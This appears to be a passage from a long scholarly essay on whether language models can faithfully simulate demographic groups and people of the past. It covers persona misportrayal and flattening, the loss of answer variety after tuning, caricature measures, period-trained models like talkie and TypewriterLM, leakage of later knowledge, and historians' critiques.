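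The explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues did not count who wrote the passages that name each group. Their experiment with names provides some indirect support. Authors' names appear beside their texts much more often than their race does, so a prompt that uses a name should draw on more text by insiders. The researchers replaced "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre" or "DeShawn Washington", and did the same for Black women, White men and White women. Names usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of insiders, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. They helped less for White men and women. The method cannot be used for non-binary or blind people, two of the groups that need it most, because names do not indicate either identity.

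### Why simulated members sound alike

The study measured variety in four ways: the share of each answer's words and word pairs that were rare among the other answers, the average distance in meaning between answers, the total variance of their Sentence-BERT embeddings, and how many of the scale's five points appeared. All four models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points in 100 answers.

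When models were prompted to answer as non-binary people, their answers were often about the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns. By contrast, one human participant explained that he identifies as transmasculine and uses both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. Wang and colleagues argue that flattening is especially harmful to groups long portrayed as one-dimensional, because it hides the differences within them, such as those between Black and White women.

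They attribute flattening to the way models learn. Because training rewards accurate prediction, they reason, a model learns to produce common answers at the expense of rare ones. The usual measure of error in this training is called cross-entropy:

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which continuation x follows a given passage, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose 70 per cent of the answers to a question express view A and 30 per cent view B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy error of 0.61. At 0.9 the error rises to 0.76, and at 0.99 to 1.39. The error is lowest when q equals p, so training on cross-entropy alone favours a model that keeps rare answers as frequent as they are in its training text.

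In practice no model reaches the minimum, and views that are rare in the text are harder to learn. Still, the mathematics makes later tuning a serious rival explanation. The experiment could not separate the two explanations because all four of its models had been tuned in some way after they learned to predict text. Even the "uncensored" model had been tuned to follow instructions.

### Models before and after tuning

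Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one family of models through its training. Each model answered six World Values Survey questions while playing real respondents from 12 countries, based on descriptions of about 60 words that covered age, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people vary as much as the real ones, and 0 means they all give the same answer.

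The family starts with a base model, Llama 3.1 70B. The Tulu 3 models build on it with instruction tuning, then preference tuning on compared answers, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ziaei also fine-tuned the preference-tuned model on other questions from the survey.

| Training stage | Answers matched | Spread, all countries | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
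|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned model, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread of the simulated responses but barely improved their accuracy. The base model's responses varied equally for Western and non-Western countries, but after instruction tuning the seven non-Western countries lost far more of that variety. After the final fine-tuning, the simulated Nigerians' responses had 11 per cent of the spread of real Nigerians' responses.

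Some of the base model's variety is noise, since its answers vary more than people's and match them less often than always choosing the most common answer to each question would (52.6 per cent). Still, its distribution of answers was closer to the human one than that of any other model tested. This comparison is weakened by a difference in prompts, as the base model received a passage to complete and the others received a chat prompt.

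Ziaei's explanation, which is close to that of Wang and colleagues, is that a model trained with cross-entropy settles on the average answer for a given description. This is true of training that minimises squared error but not of cross-entropy. The table also suggests a different cause. Instruction tuning normally uses the same cross-entropy measure as the original training, so a change of measure can't explain the loss of variety. The training text does change, which fits Kang's argument that training a model to be a helpful assistant suppresses the variety in its answers.

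Flattening can erase moral disagreement. One survey question asks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. The fine-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, but real answers varied, and the average in Kenya was 3.44. The model's answer is morally right, but it misrepresents what people think. In a simulated debate of 1787, the same tendency could give every delegate a modern view of slavery, leaving the excluded participants with nobody to argue with.

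*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested free-text replies, which are closer to what a deliberation needs. The researchers gave 59 Pew questions about the economy to the base and tuned versions of three models, then had another model sort the replies into the survey's answer options. The base models came closer to the human distribution in every comparison. Measured by word pairs, the tuned models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were, even though the researchers had raised the setting that makes output more random.

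Base models also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70 per cent of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. A tuned model can therefore produce stereotypes by making members of one group too similar and the groups too different from each other. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model may be an assistant playing a person, so that the assistant's own personality affects every character. They add that tuning might simply make output less varied, with no such personality involved.

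Tuned models were generally better when the researchers asked them to state what percentage of a group would choose each option, so they may contain more information about how opinion divides than their imitations show. This helps explain an apparent conflict with *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data. On its scale, 0 is no better than spreading answers evenly and 100 is a perfect match. The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, while the best base model scored 15.9. But the tuned models stated percentages, whereas for base models Hu and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each answer's letter. They also found that instruction tuning helps on questions where people mostly agree and hurts on questions that divide them, which are the ones that need deliberation.

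Other evidence on tuning is more mixed. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that in ten attempts at a question, a base version of Qwen3-14B gave an average of 9.3 distinct answers and the tuned version gave 3.6, but the questions were factual, and variety is less desirable there. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that conventional statistical models also produce answers that vary too little, which suggests that some of the lost variety comes from predicting individuals with limited information. It also found that removing safety training raised the variance score of gpt-oss from 0.85 to 0.90 but lowered that of Gemma3 from 0.67 to 0.45. Removing safety training does not undo instruction tuning, so this result is compatible with Ziaei's.

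These studies support the finding that models flatten groups, but not Wang and colleagues' explanation for it. Wang and colleagues expected both misportrayal and flattening to persist in newer models as long as developers train them on online text as they do now. For flattening, that now looks too pessimistic, because much of the variety is present before tuning and developers could try to preserve it. Their prediction about misportrayal is more secure, because developers can't find out who wrote an unsigned text by changing how they tune a model.

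### Attempts to restore variety

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Wang and colleagues tried values of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 with GPT-4. Its answers contained as many unusual words and phrases as people's only at 1.4, when it produced nonsense, and even then they were less varied by the other three measures. Ziaei raised the temperature of the fine-tuned Tulu model from 0 to 1.0, which changed 3.7 per cent of its answers and increased the spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Temperature can only redistribute probability among answers that already have some, and these models gave nearly all of it to one answer.

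Ziaei also replaced a random 5 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a smaller model not trained on the survey. This raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on held-out test questions, but the simulated Nigerians' answers still had only 36 per cent of the human spread. Another method, tried on GPT-4o, asks the model to state how a group's answers would be distributed and then draws individual answers from that distribution. It restored variety on the question about wife-beating but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

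Wang and colleagues recommend avoiding demographic identities in prompts when the aim is only to collect a wide range of ideas. They gave models different personas and asked for responses to three imagined situations, one of which concerned the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. Some personas were demographic, while others consisted of a political leaning, a Myers-Briggs personality type, an astrological sign or a few random facts about someone's life, such as having a cat named George. For every model, at least one kind of non-demographic persona covered as wide a range of ideas as any demographic one. Random life details usually produced the widest coverage, although models tended to repeat those details in their responses, which inflated one of the three measures.

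These alternatives are preferable because demographic prompts essentialise. GPT-4 opened some answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis", and some as a White man with "Hey buddy". Llama-2 began most answers as a Black woman with "Oh, girl". A prompt that names only a race and a gender implies that these traits should make the speaker different, and the model produces text that displays a difference.

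This advice suits surfacing arguments better than simulating populations. A researcher who wants objections to the three-fifths rule could vary the speakers' occupations, family circumstances and temperaments and still get a broad list. But an enslaved person's legal status matters in that debate, so the researcher cannot leave it out and should probably state it as one fact among many.

### Measuring caricature

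A caricature exaggerates the traits associated with a group at the expense of the question asked. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a way to measure this in free text. It has two parts. Individuation asks whether a reader could tell the simulated person from an unspecified one, and exaggeration asks whether the answer is more about the identity than the topic. The method uses only text from the model, in three sets:

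1. The persona on the topic, such as a non-binary person writing about how to read guitar music.
2. An unspecified "person" on the same topic.
3. The persona with no topic.

Individuation is measured by how accurately a simple classifier can tell the first set from the second. If it is right half the time, it does no better than chance, and there is no caricature to look for.

To measure exaggeration, Cheng and colleagues find the words that distinguish the second set from the third. For this example, the lists might include "chords" and "sheet" on one side and "identity" and "inclusive" on the other. After turning the words into numbers, they draw a line in that space from the topic words to the persona words and calculate how closely each set of texts points along it. The score is:

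exaggeration = (persona on topic − person on topic) ÷ (persona without topic − person on topic)

The score is 0 if the non-binary persona writes about guitar music as a generic person would, and 1 if its text is as much about being non-binary as when no topic is given. With invented values of −0.2 for a person on guitar music, 0.4 for a non-binary person without a topic and 0.25 for a non-binary person on guitar music, the score is (0.25 + 0.2) ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.75.

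GPT-4's actual answers illustrate a high score. Answering as a non-binary person, it called learning to read guitar music "a really empowering journey" that goes beyond the limits of gender and praised guitarists for being accepting, but said almost nothing about reading music. Answering as a man, it recommended a guide with clear steps and pictures.

Cheng and colleagues simulated online forum comments from 15 personas on 30 topics, each with a general and a specific version. The non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. General topics such as "health" produced more caricature than specific ones, which suggests that simulated deliberations should use specific questions. An enslaved participant asked "What do you think of the Constitution?" may talk about bondage in general, while asking how many seats Virginia should have makes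 it harder to avoid the question.

A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it had her praise her new vacuum cleaner. The measure also doesn't compare simulated answers with human ones. Members of a real group may have good reason to mention their identity when others wouldn't, and *CoMPosT* doesn't measure how often real non-binary guitarists mention theirs.

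Tests suggest that later models still caricature and flatten groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared self-descriptions by simulated people in five models and found that those of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas contained more words marking their group and varied less in meaning. Up to 10.5 per cent of the self-descriptions and biographies for Hispanic personas were not in English, against at most 0.8 per cent for other racial groups. The doubled group differences that Grief-Albert and colleagues found in 2025 models are another form of exaggeration. Newer models also still understate variation within groups. Ziaei found that answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had 65 per cent of the human spread. *Shachi* (2025), which presents a framework for simulating groups of agents, reproduces the caricature test, but on the older GPT-3.5-Turbo.

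An identity prompt may greatly change a speaker's greeting and preoccupations but barely change their opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's answers with Pew opinion data and found that replacing the entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. If the model's estimate for a group was wrong by 20 percentage points, a different identity would shift it by less than 0.4 points. The shift did not reliably go towards the group's real opinion, and prompts that specified race had the weakest effect.

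### Vocabulary and reasoning

Neuman distinguishes three levels at which a model could imitate a person in a given social position. Lexical mimicry copies recognisable words and stories. Attitudinal mimicry matches a group's average survey answers. Structural reconstruction reproduces how people in that position reason: which goods they trade for others, what they put first, where they disagree among themselves and how they react when their own interests are at stake. Neuman argues that only structural reconstruction would justify treating such a model as a serious simulation of moral reasoning.

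A model that writes "Hey sis" is imitating a group's vocabulary, while the silicon samples in the previous section are meant to imitate a group's attitudes. Success at one level is little evidence of success at the next. A model could learn from surveys that a group favours some policy by two to one and still be unable to predict which members would give it up, or in exchange for what.

The difference matters in a constitutional debate. Suppose a simulated enslaved delegate condemns the three-fifths rule in convincing eighteenth-century prose, and the other delegates offer to drop the rule if the slave trade continues for another 20 years. An enslaved person would have to weigh the slaveholders' power in Congress against the people whom the trade would bring, and perhaps against the risk that her own children will be sold. Imitating the prose of the period does not help a model reproduce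 that judgment. People in her position would also not all have given the same answer.

Neuman proposes tests that could separate the levels. Researchers would give people and matching personas the same dilemmas and compare their reasons, confidence and disagreements as well as their choices. They would also reverse the identities in the dilemma to see whose choices change. Personas with conflicting interests, such as a wealthy woman or a poor conservative, are especially useful because the model can't answer from a single stereotype. His essay reports no results from such tests. Park and colleagues' economic games come closest to them, and their agents predicted individual choices poorly.

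### Groups that others wrote about

All of this evidence concerns living people, so applying it to the excluded people of 1787 is an inference. That inference depends mainly on the first cause that Wang and colleagues propose. If identity prompts draw on text that names a group, and outsiders wrote much of that text, models should do worst with groups that left little writing of their own but were written about extensively. Enslaved people fit that description closely. Slaveholders, officials, travellers and white abolitionists all wrote about them at length, usually to support their own arguments.

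Black Americans today are not among the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently, despite a long history of exclusion. One possible reason is that Black authors have written a great deal about being Black, so plenty of the text that names the group now comes from insiders. If so, misportrayal depends on how much of the text about a group outsiders wrote, rather than on exclusion itself. For enslaved people in the 1780s, that share is very high.

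The available remedies would also work less well for enslaved people. Using a name helps when the model was trained on texts by people with similar names. A researcher who prompts a model with "James Madison" can draw on thousands of pages he wrote, but William, the enslaved man or boy whom Glymph found in the will of Madison's mother, left no writing under his name. A base model would not solve the problem by preserving variety either. If outsiders wrote 95 per cent of the passages in which an enslaved person appears to speak, a base model that reproduced those passages in proportion would imitate an outsider 95 per cent of the time. Its enslaved delegates would disagree with one another, but many of their disagreements would be ones that white people had about slavery.

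This makes the output hard to judge by reading it. Modern readers know enslaved people partly through the same outsiders' accounts, so a misportrayal may seem authentic because it is familiar. The comparison that revealed the problem for people with impaired vision relied on 100 of them answering the same question, and researchers can't collect such answers from enslaved people who died long ago.

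## Models trained only on old texts

Some psychologists hope that models trained on the writings of past societies could supply those missing answers. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed using such models as stand-ins for populations that nobody can study any more. They hoped the models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the texts.

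Michael Varnum, a social psychologist, explained the idea in the Scientific American interview *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* Researchers studying how people thought in the past rely on indirect evidence, such as divorce records or the words used in books. Varnum would like the kind of data that psychologists get from living participants in surveys, experiments and economic games. One reason for his optimism was that simulated participants had recently reproduced the results of 70 large survey experiments, with a correlation of about 0.9. Another was that current models resemble the Western, English-speaking populations that wrote most of their training text, which suggests that a model trained on other texts would reflect a different mentality.

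That resemblance is also the proposal's main weakness. If a model resembles the people who wrote its training text, a model trained on old texts will resemble the few who could write and publish. Varnum calls this "a really vexing challenge". He suggests adjusting the answers for what psychologists know about the effects of social class and checking them against other historical records, though he considers both remedies imperfect. Psychologists learned about those effects from modern populations, so a researcher who used them to adjust answers from 1787 would be assuming that poverty shaped opinion then as it does now. Nor could the researcher use studies of social class today to infer the opinions of people whom the law treated as property.

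### The models built since

At the time of the interview, Varnum knew of nobody who had given a modern survey to a model of this kind. Several teams have since built period-trained models, which are language models trained from scratch only on texts published before a chosen cut-off date.

Training a model from scratch on old texts is expensive, as Underwood and colleagues warned in 2025, but a model trained on modern texts inevitably retains knowledge of later events. *History LLMs*, by the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't help knowing that war followed.

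The table lists the main English-language models, along with Ranke-4B, which Göttlich and colleagues are developing in Zurich. Most of the figures come from *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which introduces TypewriterLM. Ranke-4B's exact cut-offs come from a daily.dev summary of its project page. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Model | Cut-off | Parameters | Training text |
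|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 onwards |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | British texts from 1837 onwards |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | English texts |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie-1930 | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English |

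The method also works outside English: *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese.

None of these cut-offs is near 1787. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford chose the end of 1930 because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Chronologic*, a benchmark for models of the past, that the supply of digitised text peaks in the century before 1930. TypewriterLM's collection begins in 1700, but most of it dates from 1800 to 1900. A model trained only on text from before the Philadelphia Convention would have far less to learn from.

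Even the existing models are weak by current standards. On a test of everyday reasoning, TypewriterLM scored 36 per cent and talkie 50 per cent, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. The test's modern wording partly explains the low scores. Errors made when computers convert scanned pages to text also hold these models back. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised that to 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

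A weak model can still write convincingly. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* reports that TimeCapsuleLLM, asked to continue "It was the year of our Lord 1834", described London streets "filled with protest and petition" and then mentioned Lord Palmerston, who was foreign secretary at the time. But when Luo and colleagues asked the same model about 394 events before its cut-off, it got none of them fully right.

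### Teaching an old model to converse

A period-trained model also needs fine-tuning before it can hold a conversation, but modern example conversations would bring modern opinions and manners with them.

The talkie team first fine-tuned the model on pairs of instructions and responses made from passages in old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers to a range of tasks, and trained talkie to produce answers like those Claude rated higher. Talkie's average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6.

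Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After the training, an earlier version answered in the bulleted style of a web article. A modern judge might also prefer answers with more moderate opinions, which would be much harder to notice than a change in style. The team hopes to eventually use period-trained models as judges instead.

Luo and colleagues applied a stricter rule to TypewriterLM. Each example answer comes from a passage published before the cut-off. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", every word of the answer must belong to

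V(p) ∪ A

that is, to one set or the other. A program discards any answer that breaks the rule. The first 1,000 answers received questions written by a modern model and checked by people. The researchers then trained their own 1913 model to write questions, which gave them 287,860 more pairs.

The rule keeps out modern words but not every modern idea. For example, all the words in "women should vote" appear in a passage arguing that men should vote and women should not. A modern model also chose which answers were good enough to keep. Still, the rule reduced performance surprisingly little. In a comparison on 376 prompts, judged by a modern model, one version of TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900 46.5 per cent of the time, although GPT-1900 had learned from answers that a modern model wrote without this restriction.

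### Measuring what leaks in

Leakage is the entry of later knowledge into a period-trained model. Researchers look for it by measuring how well the model predicts descriptions of events on either side of its cut-off. The usual score is

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

where P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description. In English a byte is roughly one letter or space. If a description is 100 bytes long and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁰, the score is 1.2. A higher score means that the model found the text more surprising. A model that knows nothing after 1913 should find descriptions of later events harder to predict.

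Luo and colleagues scored 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cut-off to 1.60 for those after it, and talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. A modern model, Llama 3.1, showed no such rise in the early twentieth century. Levine and colleagues had found a similar pattern for talkie with nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature. The increase was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s.

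An average can hide individual leaks, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. They counted any answer with at least one correct detail that was not in the question. The conversational version of talkie gave such answers for 53.3 per cent of events before its cut-off and 0.9 per cent of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3 and 0.6 per cent. The answers about later events amount to about nine for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and some of those could be lucky guesses. TypewriterLM's low leakage rate is less reassuring than talkie's, because it leaked nearly as often while giving correct details for a much smaller share of the events before its cut-off.

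Some leaks have traceable causes. TypewriterLM could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because its collection included a later volume of a series on American mineral resources. The catalogue dated the whole series to 1882, the year it began. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could explain that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation. The likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which has appeared since 1789. Talkie can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

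Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values could leak in without any later facts, and neither of their tests would detect that. This matters a great deal for a debate about slavery or women's rights, because a model that dated every event correctly could still give an eighteenth-century delegate twentieth-century moral views.

### An experiment on living people

*Time Machine Experiments* reports a randomised trial in which 240 people in the United States and Britain talked with either talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. The trial was about the illusion of moral decline, people's tendency to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own.

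Participants talked with their assigned model and then predicted how it would complete sentences adapted from old opinion polls. To complete one of these, the model had to judge a married woman who takes a paying job when her husband can support the household, and give a reason. Before and after the session, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much people value being kind, honest and good today, and how much people valued this 100 years ago.

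Participants who talked with talkie lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked with GPT-5.5 lowered it only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today. Each person's perceived decline is their rating of people today minus their rating of people 100 years ago. In the talkie group, this decline disappeared on average, shrinking by 0.79 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group.

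This effect may not be due to the cut-off alone, because the talkie group knew their model was historical and the two models differed in size, style and ability. The researchers also measured the effect only minutes after one session. They suggest repeating the trial with a version of talkie that its developers trained on modern web text.

The researchers do not claim to have measured what people believed in 1930, but participants still revised their opinions of those people. One participant wrote that the exercise made them think about "how hard it was to be a woman", which they had learned from talkie, a model trained largely on men's writing. The experiment did not test whether talkie's answers represented the period fairly, and the effect on participants may not depend on whether they did. A badly simulated enslaved delegate could change readers' beliefs about enslaved people as easily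 as an accurate one.

The researchers built the session around short prediction tasks partly because talkie is less able than current models to stay coherent over a long conversation. This limitation matters for simulated deliberations, which are long conversations among several speakers.

### Whose voice comes out

Luo and colleagues published the composition of TypewriterLM's training collection:

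| Source | Tokens (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Books from Harvard's library | 52,736 | 97.68% |
| Books from the British Library | 915 | 1.69% |
| British parliamentary debates | 193 | 0.36% |
| Royal Society scientific papers | 70 | 0.13% |
| Trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court | 39 | 0.07% |
| Literary texts, dialogues and pamphlets | 32 | 0.06% |

The trial records are the most likely place to find ordinary people speaking, but they supply only about one token in 1,400. Records from Parliament, which was then open only to men, supply five times as many. The collection has no texts in languages other than English, and none from English-speaking countries other than Britain and the United States. The team also dropped Harvard books whose scans converted poorly to text, which may have removed some of the more cheaply printed books.

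Talkie's developers say they trained it on books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, but they have not given the proportions or released the texts. The Zurich team plans to publish its training data. A copy of the team's project description on SourceForge calls its models "aggregate witnesses" to the written culture of their time, a more modest claim than saying they can stand in for a population.

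Benjamin Breen, a historian who tested talkie before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked 70 separate runs of the model for a profession, age and place of residence. The characters were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London and had occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. He also asked 100 runs what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, and in one response James Buchanan was president and Abraham Lincoln was expected to succeed him. A model whose assumed year varies between 1860 and 1930 may answer a question about slavery as if it were before abolition in one run and after it in the next.

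Breen attributes part of this character to the etiquette manuals, one of which dates from 1859. He suggests that fine-tuning the same model on Old Bailey testimony would cheaply produce a very different voice. That might change the model's style, but most of its content would still come from the printed books it was first trained on. The testimony also has the same problem as Lucy Buchanan's will, since the speakers were under legal pressure and somebody else wrote down their words.

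Breen also makes the closest published proposal to a hypothetical deliberation with excluded people. Researchers would use wills, parish registers and court records to simulate a thousand ordinary French people of the late eighteenth century, and have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen expects this to produce "structured speculation" about what was possible, not to reveal what happened in 1789. That makes it a form of argument surfacing. But researchers can infer little about a labourer's view of the king from an inventory of his belongings, so the model would have to supply that view from what other people had printed.

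### The historians' objection

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) criticize the chatbot talkie. They argue that its team used text that was easy to obtain, that white, male and elite writers probably dominate this text, and that advertising the chatbot as "from 1930" presents those writers' opinions as the opinion of the age. When Polay and colleagues asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no, because the races should be kept apart. They point out that historians have spent decades recovering other people's experiences from colonial ledgers, oral traditions and the margins of official documents. Very little of that material exists in a form a model could learn from.

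The developers wanted everything to be publicly available, David Duvenaud told the podcast *Hard Fork*, and the 1930 cut-off brought "almost zero legal headaches". They kept mainly to English because they are native speakers and needed to check the documents themselves. They call adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more diverse perspectives. They described the usual safeguards against offensive answers as putting a thumb on the scale. Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already introduced bias.

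Chloë Farr discussed the project with two of the developers five months before the release, and says they showed little interest in her questions about what the collection would leave out. After the release, the team added a filter that hides potentially offensive answers until the user asks to see them. The historians want the training data released and future models designed with archivists and historians. The team has said it intends to work with historians, but it does not appear to have answered the article.

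The criticism of the training texts is stronger than the criticism of the missing safeguards. A filter hides a racist answer without adding any other view, and a simulated debate about segregation needs both a defender of segregation and someone who can reply with equal knowledge. The printed record contains some people who could reply. When Underwood and colleagues searched for under-represented perspectives for their benchmark, they found works by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books published in Bombay, Madras and Tokyo. Developers could give such books more weight in training, but this could only amplify people who managed to publish. Luo and colleagues say that they have not systematically studied how the mix of sources affects their model, so nobody knows how much the change would help.

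### Texts and minds

Thierry Poibeau (2026), whom Underwood and colleagues cite, raises a doubt that would remain even if a collection included everyone: a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them. People write for a reader and a purpose, so a perfect model of the Massachusetts petition would reproduce the arguments that the enslaved petitioners made to legislators, but not what the men said to one another.

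Varnum could answer that models trained on modern text have reproduced the results of many experiments on modern people, so some psychology must survive in writing. But the agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews predicted choices involving money poorly, and old texts, like interviews, mostly preserve what people say about themselves. Breen rejects the idea that a model could reveal Lincoln's private reasoning about emancipation, but thinks one could help historians explore the assumptions and vocabulary available to a person of the time.

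Poibeau's doubt is most damaging to population simulation, which requires knowing what people believed. Argument surfacing can still work if the doubt is justified, as long as somebody wrote the argument down, because an argument can be useful whether or not its author believed it.

### What a cut-off removes

A cut-off removes hindsight, but it also removes most of what excluded people and their descendants later published. In the late 1930s, interviewers for the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal programme, recorded more than 2,300 accounts from formerly enslaved Americans. These accounts postdate talkie's cut-off, as do Trouillot's book, Ablavsky and Allread's history of the Native debates and Glymph's reading of the Buchanan will. These works contain hindsight, but some also contain previously unprinted evidence from the period.

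The Civil Rights Act leak illustrates the conflict. Luo and colleagues were right to treat it as contamination in a model meant to represent 1913. But the passage they identified as its likely source is about Martin Luther King Jr. and the people who joined him in the civil rights movement. Better filtering will make period-trained models more faithful to their dates by removing more passages like that one.

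A researcher simulating the 1787 convention could use two models. A period-trained model, if anyone managed to build one for so early a date, could play the delegates, whose kind of writing survives in print. A modern model could play the excluded participants, using documents that historians have recovered since. But an enslaved participant played by the modern model would have two centuries of hindsight that the delegates lacked, and any argument she won might depend on it.

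## Testing whether a model can answer as a person of the past

Before using a model to play a delegate of 1787, or someone the delegates excluded, a researcher should have some evidence that its answers suit the period. Anachronistic facts are fairly easy to catch, but wording can be anachronistic too. An 1888 medical textbook called the beat of the ventricle "the real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model called the heart's contraction and relaxation the "primary driver". In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues point out that every word of the modern answer existed in 1888, but that "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The phrases also differ in meaning, because "real cause" implies that there is only one cause and "primary driver" allows for others.

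### Prompting, fine-tuning and training from scratch

In their 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues compared three ways of getting a model to write period prose. To test prompting, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style, with either one or 20 examples from the period. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, using about $1,440 of computing time.

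The researchers then estimated the date of each continuation with a program they had trained to date American texts. The estimates for GPT-1914 peaked in the early twentieth century, as did those for the real books, but the estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first. The researchers measured each model's mismatch with the real books by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example and 0.350 for GPT-4o with 20, so extra examples did not help.

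After fine-tuning on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations, the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of 0.002, which seemed to solve the problem. But the dating program probably relied on coarse features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also asked people to judge the continuations.

The researchers chose 250 passages from the period on subjects that people now understand differently. One described Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and another described beri-beri, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus instead of poor nutrition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of the passages and had it answer questions about the others. Three experts judged whether its answers, and those of two untuned models, were plausible for a writer in 1914. In a separate "intruder test", other experts saw the real passage beside one answer from each model and had to pick the real one.

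| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Book from 1905–1914 | not tested | 56% |

The plausibility judgments are hard to interpret. The experts agreed on 79 per cent of answers, but they would have agreed on more than half by chance, given how often they gave each judgment. They often had to do research first, and some questions had no clear answer, such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone judging a simulated slaveholder would face the same difficulty. The intruder test is more informative because it includes the real passage. Fine-tuning made the model more convincing, but experts still picked the real passage nearly twice as often as the fine-tuned model's answer.

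The untuned models often failed more obviously. Up to a fifth of their answers contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 would have written.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require training on period prose from scratch. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) supports this for research on how language changes, finding that models trained from scratch stayed within period boundaries better than fine-tuned ones. *TimeCapsule* (2026) presents a model trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875 and argues that a model must be "structurally incapable of knowing the present" to simulate the past authentically.

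However, the experts never judged GPT-1914, whose continuations were less coherent than GPT-4o's. Later information also leaks into period-trained models. Luo and colleagues note that talkie correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

### A right answer depends on who is answering

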